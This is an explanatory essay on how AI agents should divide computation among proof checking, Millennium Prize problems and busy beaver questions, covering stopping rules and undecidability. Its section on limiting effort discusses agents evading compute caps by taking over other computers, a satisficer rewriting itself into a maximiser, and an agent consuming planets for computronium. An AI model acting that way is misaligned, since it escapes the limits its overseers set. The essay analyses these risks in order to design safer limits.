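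The remaining doubt is about Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) starts from the known result that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent together with an assumption that infinitely many very large infinite sets exist. The paper adds that Lean can prove a formula about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when that extended set theory can. Mathematicians can write the Riemann hypothesis as such a formula, so relying on a Lean proof of it amounts to relying on the extended set theory. If that theory were contradictory, it would prove every statement, and all 36 checkers could accept a proof of a false one while working perfectly. Someone worried about this would do better to prove the hypothesis again from weaker assumptions than to run another checker.

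Bostrom's agent could still use its computronium to look for kinds of error that nobody has imagined, and no formula gives the return on that search. But all further checking combined cannot gain more than the value of removing the remaining doubt. If that doubt is one in ten thousand and the proof is worth 100 points, perfect certainty is worth a hundredth of a point. That would not justify buying much hardware at ordinary prices, but it might be enough to justify taking a planet apart if the agent gives up almost nothing by doing so.

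### Proofs that no machine has checked

Most mathematical proofs have never gone through a formal checker, and more doubt remains about them than about those that have. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, and it withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. Because the same error affected all three papers, anyone who had counted them as separate successes would have been wrong about all of them.

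About 45 per cent of the papers in the release came with Lean code, according to Xena, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Having code does not settle whether a paper is correct, since in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. By mid-November people had not yet applied the four tests to many of the other papers, although the post's author saw no reason to expect failures.

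Human readers can also run out of ways to reduce doubt. When Thomas Hales submitted his computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, the referees worked for years and ended up 99 per cent certain that it was correct. They could not check all the computer calculations, and more reading would not have changed that. Hales then turned to formal proof, which took about 20 years of human labour (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI has since made that kind of check much faster, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

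### Telling the agent when to stop

The simplest remedy is to let the agent stop once its doubt falls to a threshold, such as one in a million. Starting from 10 per cent, it needs five independent checks and no more, however little computation each one takes. But if the shared error is one in ten thousand, as in the table, no number of ordinary checks will reach the threshold. The agent will then look for new kinds of check, perhaps indefinitely, so a cautious threshold can bring back the unlimited demand it was meant to remove. A looser threshold, such as one in a thousand, avoids this, but nobody knows exactly how large the shared error is.

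Another remedy is to limit effort directly, for example to 100 thread-hours of checking. This works whatever the agent doubts, and it suits rechecking because people know roughly how long a check takes. It suits the search for a proof less well, because people who don't know how hard the proof is to find may set the limit too low. The limit also has to cover everything the agent sets in motion. Otherwise the agent could use one of its 100 hours to write a program that takes over other computers, which would defeat the purpose of the limit.

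A satisficer is an agent that looks for a good enough result instead of the best one. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued against relying on satisficers in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is an agent that values each paperclip at one point and aims for an expected score of nine. It can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, without counting them obsessively. But if it can rewrite itself, it can also reach its target by becoming a maximiser, which seeks the highest expected score. A maximiser's expected score is normally at least as high as a satisficer's, so it would also reach nine if the satisficer would. Rewriting itself may be the simpler option when that is easy and the satisficer's own plan is complicated.

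The argument shows only that the target doesn't rule out building a powerful maximiser, which is a weaker claim than the one in the post's title. An agent whose proof has already passed enough checks meets its target by doing nothing. If it also prefers whichever acceptable plan takes the least work, it will stop there. An agent with the same preference whose proof is one check short will run a checker for a few minutes. The argument is stronger before the proof exists, when every direct plan is long and building a powerful maximiser might be the shortest plan.

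Jessica Taylor, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a different rule in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer chooses a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action and might model what a competent person would do. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. If *q* is 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution models a mathematician who would start dismantling planets once in a trillion cases, the quantilizer will do so at most once in ten billion. Taylor proved that the expected harm, however one measures it, is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, and that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

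Quantilizing is close to ideal for rechecking a proof. The most thorough 1 per cent of mathematicians might run every checker in the Arena and write a new one, but they do not build computronium, so an agent that samples from their behaviour will hardly use more computation because of its doubts. Quantilizing at 1 per cent makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the agent simply imitated mathematicians. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, these factors multiply, and three steps allow a factor of a million, so it should choose whole plans at once.

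The factor also limits success. Claude had forecast a 0.05 per cent chance of a Riemann proof within 40 days. If a base distribution of research plans had that chance of success, a quantilizer at 1 per cent could raise it to 5 per cent at most. A smaller *q* would improve the odds but loosen the limit on harm by the same factor.

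## Dividing agents among the Millennium Prize Problems: when the difficulty is unknown

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI set AI agents to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems at once, including the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew how much computation any of the problems would take. An agent searching for a proof can't tell how close it is to finding one, yet it has to decide when to move on to another problem.

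### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The prize problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that the company had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that its newest internal model was performing far better than earlier ones. The company gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down, so the effort did not depend on guessing correctly which was true.

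The agents also tried some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours by finding a breakdown. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. After the groups tried various approaches, the company collected the most useful findings from each and passed them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes singularity about 88 hours after the first agents had started, and translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

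The whole effort used about 300 billion output tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time, and about 130 billion of them went to Navier–Stokes. The other five prize problems received at most 34 billion each on average, and probably less, because the remainder also covered work on other problems. Willison's blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, put the 300 billion tokens at $15 million, using the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. The true cost of the stronger internal model is unknown, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated several million dollars.

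These figures don't include earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years developing a method that builds a singularity from an infinite series of layers, and Quanta Magazine reports that the result relied heavily on it. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and if that method had not been in the literature, the same problem might have taken far more than 130 billion tokens.

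### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

A month later, OpenAI spread its effort much more widely, giving a model about 4,000 open problems. The 722 manuscripts the company released on 6 October contained solutions to or progress on 372 of them (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

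Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert those three hours to between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, but stress that the conversion is rough. By their count, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 6 per cent of the 4,000 the model tried, and special cases for another 27 per cent of the 372. If the failed attempts also used about 10 million tokens each, all 4,000 used 40 billion in total, less than a third of what Navier–Stokes took.

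One result did not come from the standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that OpenAI used much more than three hours of computation on it. It is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, showing that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8.

### When to give up

If an agent knows its chance of success on each attempt, past failures don't affect whether it should try again, just as a run of tails doesn't change the odds of a fair coin. If one more attempt was worth the computation at the beginning, it is still worth it after a million failures. Failures give an agent a reason to give up only when it doesn't know its chances, because each failure is then evidence that they are low.

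Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model of this situation. Each problem has a fixed difficulty, the amount of effort at which it yields, and no smaller amount earns anything. Someone who can't even guess the order of magnitude might treat every order of magnitude between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b* as equally likely. A difficulty between one and ten billion tokens is then as likely as one between ten and a hundred billion. After *t* units of effort, with "ln" for the natural logarithm, the model gives:

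```
chance of having succeeded by t       = ln(t/a) / ln(b/a)
chance of still having failed at t    = ln(b/t) / ln(b/a)
prior chance that unit t is the one   = 1 / (t · ln(b/a))
```

An agent that has reached *t* without success can rule out every smaller difficulty. Dividing the third line by the second gives the chance that the next unit succeeds:

```
1 / (t · ln(b/t))
```

The lower limit drops out because the agent has already passed it. If a solution is worth *V* and a unit of computation costs *c*, the agent should continue as long as *V* / (*t* ln(*b*/*t*)) is greater than *c*.

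Suppose a proof is worth $100 million, tokens cost $50 per million and the upper limit is 10^15 tokens. After 130 billion tokens without success, the next ten billion have about a 0.8 per cent chance of finding the proof. That chance is worth about $830,000 and the tokens cost $500,000, so the agent continues. At about 240 billion tokens, the next ten billion are worth no more than they cost, and the agent gives up after spending $12 million. If the lower limit was a billion tokens, the agent started with a 40 per cent chance of finding a proof by then.

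If tokens cost a tenth as much, the agent continues to about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 15 times as many as at the original price, and spends about $18 million instead of $12 million. Its chance of success rises by 19 percentage points to 59 per cent because, under this model, every doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the chance. Cotton-Barratt calls this logarithmic returns.

With only the million-dollar prize at stake, the agent would give up after about 1.5 billion tokens, or $75,000. OpenAI used nearly 90 times as many on Navier–Stokes and does not intend to claim the prize. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was curious whether its models could match the rumoured success of Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. On the assumptions above, continuing at 130 billion tokens made sense only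 if the proof was worth at least $58 million to the company, and a demonstration of its model's abilities may well have been worth that much.

The rule does not account for what happens near the upper limit. The chance of success per token falls until the agent has covered about 37 per cent of the range from zero to *b*, then rises because the solution must lie in the shrinking range that remains. An agent should therefore sometimes keep going while the chance is low. In the example, it should do so once the price falls below about 34 cents per million tokens. It then never gives up, although in the worst case it spends $335 million on a proof worth $100 million. On average it would spend about $24 million.

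The choice may also be between searching now and searching later. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) compares spending a dollar on research today with investing it for a year first. Let *B* be the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, *i* the interest rate, and *k* a measure of how tractable the problem is, roughly 1/ln(*b*/*t*). Spending should stop once the total reaches *kB*/*i*. If *k* is 1/15 and the interest rate is 3 per cent, this is about twice the yearly benefit.

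Cotton-Barratt notes that *i* should also reflect changes in the cost of research. If a dollar will buy twice as much research next year, *i* is about 100 per cent and spending should pause once it reaches a fifteenth of the yearly benefit. Better models have the same effect as lower prices. OpenAI's model was still in training during the Navier–Stokes effort, and the company moved its agents to a newer version partway through.

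### Choosing the next problem

When several problems are open, the next token should go to the one with the highest chance of success multiplied by the value of a solution. If all the problems are equally valuable and the agent knows equally little about each, that is the problem that has received the fewest tokens, so agents should start out spread evenly across the problems. If some problems are worth more, each should get tokens roughly in proportion to its value, a rule that Cotton-Barratt conjectured for people who know the benefits but not the difficulties.

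OpenAI's decision to start on all the problems at once fits this rule. Its later focus on Navier–Stokes makes sense only because it had learned something. Suppose that each prize problem has received 30 billion tokens when the Euler solution arrives, and that the solution lowers the upper limit for Navier–Stokes from 10^15 tokens to 10^12. The chance of success per token on Navier–Stokes then triples. Navier–Stokes should get all new tokens until it has received about 185 billion, six times as many as each of the others. In the real effort, the agents found the proof at 130 billion tokens, before reaching that total.

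A rumour can have the same effect. If an agent believes that someone has solved a problem with at most 10^12 tokens, it expects the whole search to cost no more than $50 million, so it has no reason to give up on a proof worth $100 million. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was inaccurate. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a version of the Euler problem, but had only an unverified proof of an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI found its proof anyway. Willison wonders whether merely knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now lead people to spend millions of dollars trying to publish one first.

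The same trade-off arises within a single problem, because an agent has to divide its effort among approaches. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models a solver who can spend resources to think up a new approach at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and effort on a valid one eventually leads to a breakthrough, but this takes longer if the problem is hard. When an approach has not yet produced a breakthrough, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

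Suppose that half of all approaches are valid and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A week on a valid approach succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the problem is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard. After a failed week on approach A, the chance that A is valid drops from 50 to 33 per cent. If a week on approach B also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard. A's failure is weaker evidence against A if the problem is hard, so the chance that A is valid rises to 38 per cent.

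Wu proves that the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. The solver puts more and more effort into its existing approaches before starting another. If the solver knew how hard the problem was, it would never go back to an approach it had dropped.

Whole problems can become promising again in much the same way. In early September, OpenAI moved agents from the Riemann hypothesis and other problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had its partial result by the end of the month, and Alpöge and Claude had a full proof in November. Moving the agents may still have been the right decision in September, given what OpenAI knew about the two problems.

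### Many attempts at many problems

If an agent makes *k* independent attempts at one problem and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. At *p* = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent with a hundred attempts and almost 100 per cent with a thousand.

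A collection of problems behaves differently. Suppose it contains six groups of equal size, with *p* equal to one in ten for the first, one in a hundred for the second, and so on down to one in a million.

| Attempts per problem | One problem with *p* = 1% | Average over the six groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 29.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 45.6% |
| 10,000 | just under 100% | 62.3% |

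Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group, adding about 17 percentage points. The average therefore grows logarithmically with attempts, even though each problem follows an exponential curve. This pattern ends when the agent reaches the hardest group, and after ten million attempts per problem, almost nothing is left to solve.

If harder groups are also smaller, the result is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the unsolved share by the same factor. If each group is half the size of the one before, each tenfold increase halves that share. Bradley Brown and colleagues found such a pattern in 2024 when they let language models try mathematics problems many times. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explained it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). They confirmed that the failure rate on each of 128 competition problems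 fell exponentially with more attempts. They then proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent β if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with a tiny success rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(β−1).

That exponent also determines when an agent should stop. Cotton-Barratt considers an alternative model in which difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and a tail that thins as a power law. After *t* units without success, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/*t*, where α describes how quickly the tail thins. A power law with exponent β in repeated sampling gives the same formula, with α equal to β. An agent facing a problem from such a collection should stop once it has spent α times the value of a solution, whatever the price of a token.

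Very small success rates are hard to measure, however. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the organisation tests new models on a set of unsolved problems, with four tries per problem and a million output tokens per try. A model with a one in a hundred chance per try would fail all four 96 per cent of the time, and a model with a one in a million chance would nearly always fail all four. Four failures therefore barely distinguish a problem that needs a hundred tries from one that needs a million. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by fitting a curve to the success rates across a whole collection of problems, including the number of problems with no successes. On artificial data, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method.

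Cotton-Barratt had earlier argued that whole research fields should show logarithmic returns if their problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and the easier ones are not systematically more valuable. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, and works on them all in parallel. It solves 16 with the first 200 units of effort, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000. Returns diminish slightly more slowly than logarithmic returns would, because effort from solved problems moves to the remaining ones. In a real field, new problems would probably replace the solved ones.

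### Wrong answers that pass

All of these curves hold only if someone can recognise a success. If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts also produce more accepted wrong answers. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gives a correct proof and another one in a thousand gives a wrong proof that the checker accepts. The first proof to pass is then correct only half the time, however long the agent continues. On a problem where one attempt in a million is correct and the checker accepts wrong proofs at the same rate as before, the first proof to pass is correct about one time in a thousand.

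With enough attempts, some answer will thus almost certainly pass, but the chance that it is right has a much lower limit. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out this limit in 2024, using programs that pass an incomplete set of tests but are still wrong. If wrong answers also do harm, the agent may do best not to try. On the harder problem above, it loses on average by trying if a wrong answer does even a hundredth as much harm as a right one does good.

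Expert readers also make mistakes when checking proofs. In February 2026, OpenAI posted its model's attempts at ten research problems. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the company at first thought the attempt at the second problem was likely correct, but concluded that the proof was wrong after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

### How evenly is difficulty spread?

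The stopping rule assumes that every order of magnitude of difficulty is equally likely, which nobody can check directly for a single unsolved problem. Cotton-Barratt offers this assumption as a rough approximation when no tenfold range of difficulty seems more than about 30 per cent likely.

The problems that AI solved in 2026 varied greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens behind ten results from that summer would cost about $2,000, an average of about $200 each. Navier–Stokes cost $6.5 million, about 30,000 times that average. The comparison is rough because the models and prices differed, and it leaves out unsolved problems. It supports a spread of at least four orders of magnitude, but it is little help in judging whether problems are spread evenly across that range.

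In *Part 4* (2015) of his series, Cotton-Barratt finds that drug approvals, falling production costs and historical research progress support logarithmic returns. This evidence is about whole fields, so it applies to a single problem only if that problem resembles a random draw from its field, but the Millennium Prize Problems are famous because attempts to solve them failed. The evidence from repeated sampling suggests that there are fewer problems at each harder level, but it comes from small models working on competition problems with known answers.

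Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers lines of inquiry whose promise varies by many orders of magnitude. A searcher who takes the best ones first can make only limited total progress, though for a long time this progress looks much like logarithmic growth.

The next table shows how the stopping point for a $100 million proof depends on the assumption. Any lower limit is a billion tokens unless stated otherwise.

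| Belief about the difficulty | Stop at $50 per million tokens | Stop at $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread up to 10^15 tokens | 240 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| Evenly spread up to 10^18 | 126 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Evenly spread up to 10^12 | never gives up | never gives up |
| Evenly spread from 10^13 to 10^15 | never starts | never starts |
| Pareto tail with α = 0.5 | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
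| Evenly spread up to 10^15, but an even chance that no solution exists | 86 billion | 960 billion |

Raising the upper limit a thousandfold only about halves the stopping point, because the limit enters through a logarithm. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about tractability in general, and this weak dependence helps because people are bad at guessing tractability. Lowering the limit by the same factor removes the stopping point, because even the longest possible search then costs less than the proof is worth. The limit can be this low when someone already knows a slow method that is certain to work.

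The lower limit on the tokens a solution needs matters most before the search begins. If every solution needs at least ten trillion tokens, an agent paying $50 per million would spend $500 million before it could succeed. An agent that wrongly assumed the number needed was spread evenly from a billion tokens upward would waste $12 million before giving up.

One way to test the assumption would be to rerun the same model on fresh copies of the 4,000 problems with ten times the computation, and then with a hundred times. If returns are logarithmic, the second increase should add about as many new solutions as the first. If difficulty has a thinning tail, it should add fewer. If most of the problems need much more than three hours of thinking, it could add far more.

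## The busy beaver function: problems that may have no reachable answer

An agent that gives up on a prize problem can't tell whether the problem is impossible or merely hard. Mathematicians have proved that, for some classes of question, no method can always tell the two apart. The best-known example is whether a computer program will ever finish. For programs of a given size, the busy beaver function gives the longest anyone could have to wait to find out.

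### Turing machines and their longest runs

A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, now called states, and a tape of squares that it scans one at a time. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next. In the version that busy beaver researchers use, the tape has no end in either direction and every square starts at 0. At each step, the machine writes a 0 or a 1, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state, or else it halts. This machine has two states and starts in state A:

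| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state Turing machine takes before halting. Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962. One two-state machine halts on its sixth step, leaving four 1s on the tape, and every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or never halts, so BB(2) = 6. The function's first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

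BB(*n*) is a definite number for every *n*, because there are only finitely many machines with *n* states, but no program can compute it for every *n*. If one could, a Turing machine could write a number *n* on its tape, compute BB(*n*), and then take that many further steps before halting. The computing part needs the same number of states whatever *n* is, and writing *n* takes about one state per binary digit. If the computing part needs 10,000 states, the machine for *n* = 11,000 has about 10,014, which is fewer than *n*. But it halts after more than BB(*n*) steps, which contradicts the definition of BB(*n*).

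A program that gave only an upper limit on BB(*n*) would lead to the same contradiction, because the machine could count up to the limit instead. BB(*n*) therefore outgrows every function a program can compute. Similar reasoning shows that no program can always find the shortest description of a text, which matters for text prediction.

The halting problem is to decide, for any given machine, whether it ever halts. A program that solved it could also compute BB(*n*), by discarding the *n*-state machines that never halt and timing the rest. No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*, so the halting problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single program answers it correctly in every case. Individual cases can still be easy. For example, a machine with no instruction to halt will run forever.

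### Five states, then six

In September 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. No five-state machine that halts runs longer, but nobody could prove this until 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues describe the proof in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They wrote it in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. There are about 17 trillion five-state machines, but most differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach, so the proof has to determine whether only 181,385,789 of them halt.

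If the volunteers had known that BB(5) was at most 47,176,870, they could simply have run each machine on the list for that many steps, and any machine still running would never halt. At a billion steps a second, one processor would have finished in at most 99 days. But nobody knew the limit, so the volunteers had to prove in other ways that the non-halting machines never halt. In the simplest case, a machine returns to exactly the same state, tape and position, so it must repeat forever. Other machines never repeat exactly and need more complicated proofs.

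BB(6) is still unknown. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page in the volunteers' online encyclopedia, lists the machines that have raised its lower bound. These are some of them:

| Discovery | BB(6) is at least |
|---|---|
| 1964 | 436 |
| 1982 | 4,208,824 |
| 1990 | 8.7 × 10^15 |
| 2001 | 3.0 × 10^1,730 |
| 2010 | 7.4 × 10^36,534 |
| 2022 | 10↑↑15 |
| June 2025 | 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 |

The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10) and 10↑↑15 has 15 tens. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), someone who carved a digit of the 2022 bound into every atom in the cosmos would run out of atoms before making measurable progress. The 2025 bound is the last of three towers. The first has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. A contributor known as mxdys found the machine behind this bound, and its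 instructions fit into 41 characters. Nobody watched it run to the end; researchers time machines like this with programs that prove rules about how the tape changes and then skip ahead.

On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 1,303 undecided six-state machines. Volunteers had run all of them for at least ten trillion steps.

### What running a machine longer can show

If a machine halts, an agent that can only run it will find this out by running it for long enough. But the agent can never stop and conclude that the machine runs forever, because a machine that has taken ten trillion steps might halt on the next one.

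A solar system's worth of hardware performing 10^50 steps a second for ten billion years would complete about 3 × 10^67 steps. That is far more than the volunteers have run, but almost nothing compared with the run of the six-state champion. If an undecided machine halts only after a run as long as the champion's, no physical computer will reach that halt by simulating the machine step by step.

New arguments have helped more than longer runs. One volunteer ran existing programs with much higher computation limits on 2,728 undecided machines and settled 11 of them. Later, when 1,534 machines remained, a new method from mxdys settled 113 on its first use. The number of solved machines rose noticeably in September 2026, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, attributes much of the rise to AI solvers. Computation helps mainly by finding proofs that machines never halt.

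Whether Antihydra, one of the undecided machines, halts depends on a sequence of whole numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each term is the previous term plus half of it, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. If odd and even terms were as random as coin flips, the first million terms would contain about 500,000 of each. The odd terms would then be about 500,000 short of the number needed to halt, and the chance that they would ever make up the shortfall would be less than one in 10^100,000. That is enough for an agent that wants only a very probable answer, but not for one that needs a proof, because nobody knows how to prove that the sequence keeps behaving like coin flips. Finding the exact value of BB(6) requires proving whether Antihydra halts, or at least that it can't be the champion.

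Whether more computation is worthwhile also depends on the scoring rule. If an agent scores one point for every step its best six-state machine takes before halting, its score has a ceiling, because BB(6) is finite. But at any ordinary price for computation, even a one in 10^100 chance of another jump like the one in 2025 would justify spending everything the agent has. If the agent instead scores 100 points for naming the six-state machine that runs longest before halting, it may already have the full score without knowing it. Marxen and Buntrock were in that position for 35 years with their five-state machine.

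### Machines that set theory cannot settle

For larger machines, even a proof may be impossible. A machine can be designed to list every proof from the axioms of standard set theory (ZFC) and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It halts only if the axioms contradict each other. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. A statement that a set of axioms can neither prove nor refute is *independent* of them.

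If this machine has *n* states, ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(*n*) either. A proof that BB(*n*) equals some number *k* would let mathematicians run the machine for *k* steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that it never would.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit machine whose behavior ZFC cannot settle. It had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record was down to 432, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Four more improvements between 11 and 21 October 2026, most of them made with help from AI models, ended with Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine. The smallest *n* for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(*n*) is therefore at least 6 and at most 215. Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, wondered whether it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

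Whether a problem is independent depends on which axioms an agent uses. In November, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, shared news of a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a weaker set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations cannot prove that this machine runs forever, but ZFC can. An agent could similarly settle the 215-state machine by adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent. But the enlarged system would be unable to settle some other machine, and no amount of computation can certify that a new axiom is true. An agent told to find BB(*n*) for successive *n* will eventually need new axioms as well as more hardware.

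### Why a proof search has no limit known in advance

Planning a search for a proof would be much easier if an agent had a formula for calculating, from a statement's length, how long its shortest proof could be if it has one. The agent could check every text up to that length and then stop.

A formula that gave the maximum proof length an agent needs to check for any statement would solve the halting problem. If a machine *M* halts, the statement "*M* halts" has a proof, because a record of the run proves it. The agent could compute the maximum length from the formula and check every text up to that length. If it found no proof, it would know that *M* never halts. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program can compute such a formula.

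There are only finitely many provable statements of any given length, so a maximum exists for each length, but the agent has no general way to calculate it. Narrower classes of question can have limits that are easy to calculate. For example, an agent needs at most 11 trial divisions to find out whether 1,009 is prime. But for an arbitrary conjecture, the agent has to use judgement to set the upper limit on difficulty in the earlier stopping rule.

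An agent can guard against trying to prove a false statement by alternating between looking for a proof and looking for a refutation. If a proof exists, this at most doubles the computation needed to find it. If every statement had a proof or a refutation, the search would always end, and an agent could use it to decide whether any given machine halts. No algorithm can do that, so some statements must have neither. The agent could also look for a proof that a statement is independent, meaning that it has neither, but such a proof normally has to assume that the axioms are consistent.

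| Status of the statement | Look for a proof | Also look for a refutation | Also look for a proof of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable | ends | ends | ends |
| Refutable | never ends | ends | ends |
| Independent, with a proof of this | never ends | never ends | ends |
| Independent, with no proof of this | never ends | never ends | never ends |

The last row can't be empty either. If a machine halts, the statement that it halts is provable, so showing that the statement is refutable or independent would show that the machine never halts. A search for a proof, a refutation, or a proof of independence would therefore solve the halting problem if it always ended. An agent whose search has not ended may eventually find a long proof or may search forever, and no general test can determine which.

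Nobody knows which row applies to P versus NP, one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, recounts that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. Researchers had considered it a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. P versus NP was still unsolved, and nobody has ruled out that it is independent of ZFC.

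### Counterexamples and the continuum hypothesis

A single counterexample can refute some statements. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an inequality that turns the Riemann hypothesis into a statement of this kind. Let σ(*n*) be the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and let *H*ₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*n*. The hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number *n* from 1 upwards satisfies

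```
σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ)
```

For *n* = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A machine could test 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt at the first number that fails. Other machines have the same property, including a 744-state example on BusyBeaverWiki. *The Riemann Hypothesis in Computer Science* (Matiyasevich, 2018) gives one with 128 instructions that stores whole numbers in 24 registers instead of on a tape.

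Before November 2026, running any of these machines could have refuted the hypothesis but could never have proved it. The proof implies that none of them will ever halt. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) explains that anyone who knew BB(744) could have settled the hypothesis by running the 744-state machine for BB(744) + 1 steps. The same method would work for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, with a machine of only 27 states. But that would take far too many steps to run, and finding BB(27) would first require deciding whether the Goldbach machine halts.

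If a statement of this kind is independent of ZFC, it must be true. If it were false, some number would be a counterexample, and a calculation with that number would refute the statement in ZFC. A proof that the Riemann hypothesis is independent of ZFC would therefore also show that it is true.

Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both are infinite. His continuum hypothesis is the conjecture that no set has a size in between. A counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers, so no finite calculation could check it. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute the hypothesis, by describing a restricted universe of sets in which all the axioms and the hypothesis hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it either, by adding real numbers to a universe of sets until the hypothesis failed. Both results assume that ZFC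 is consistent.

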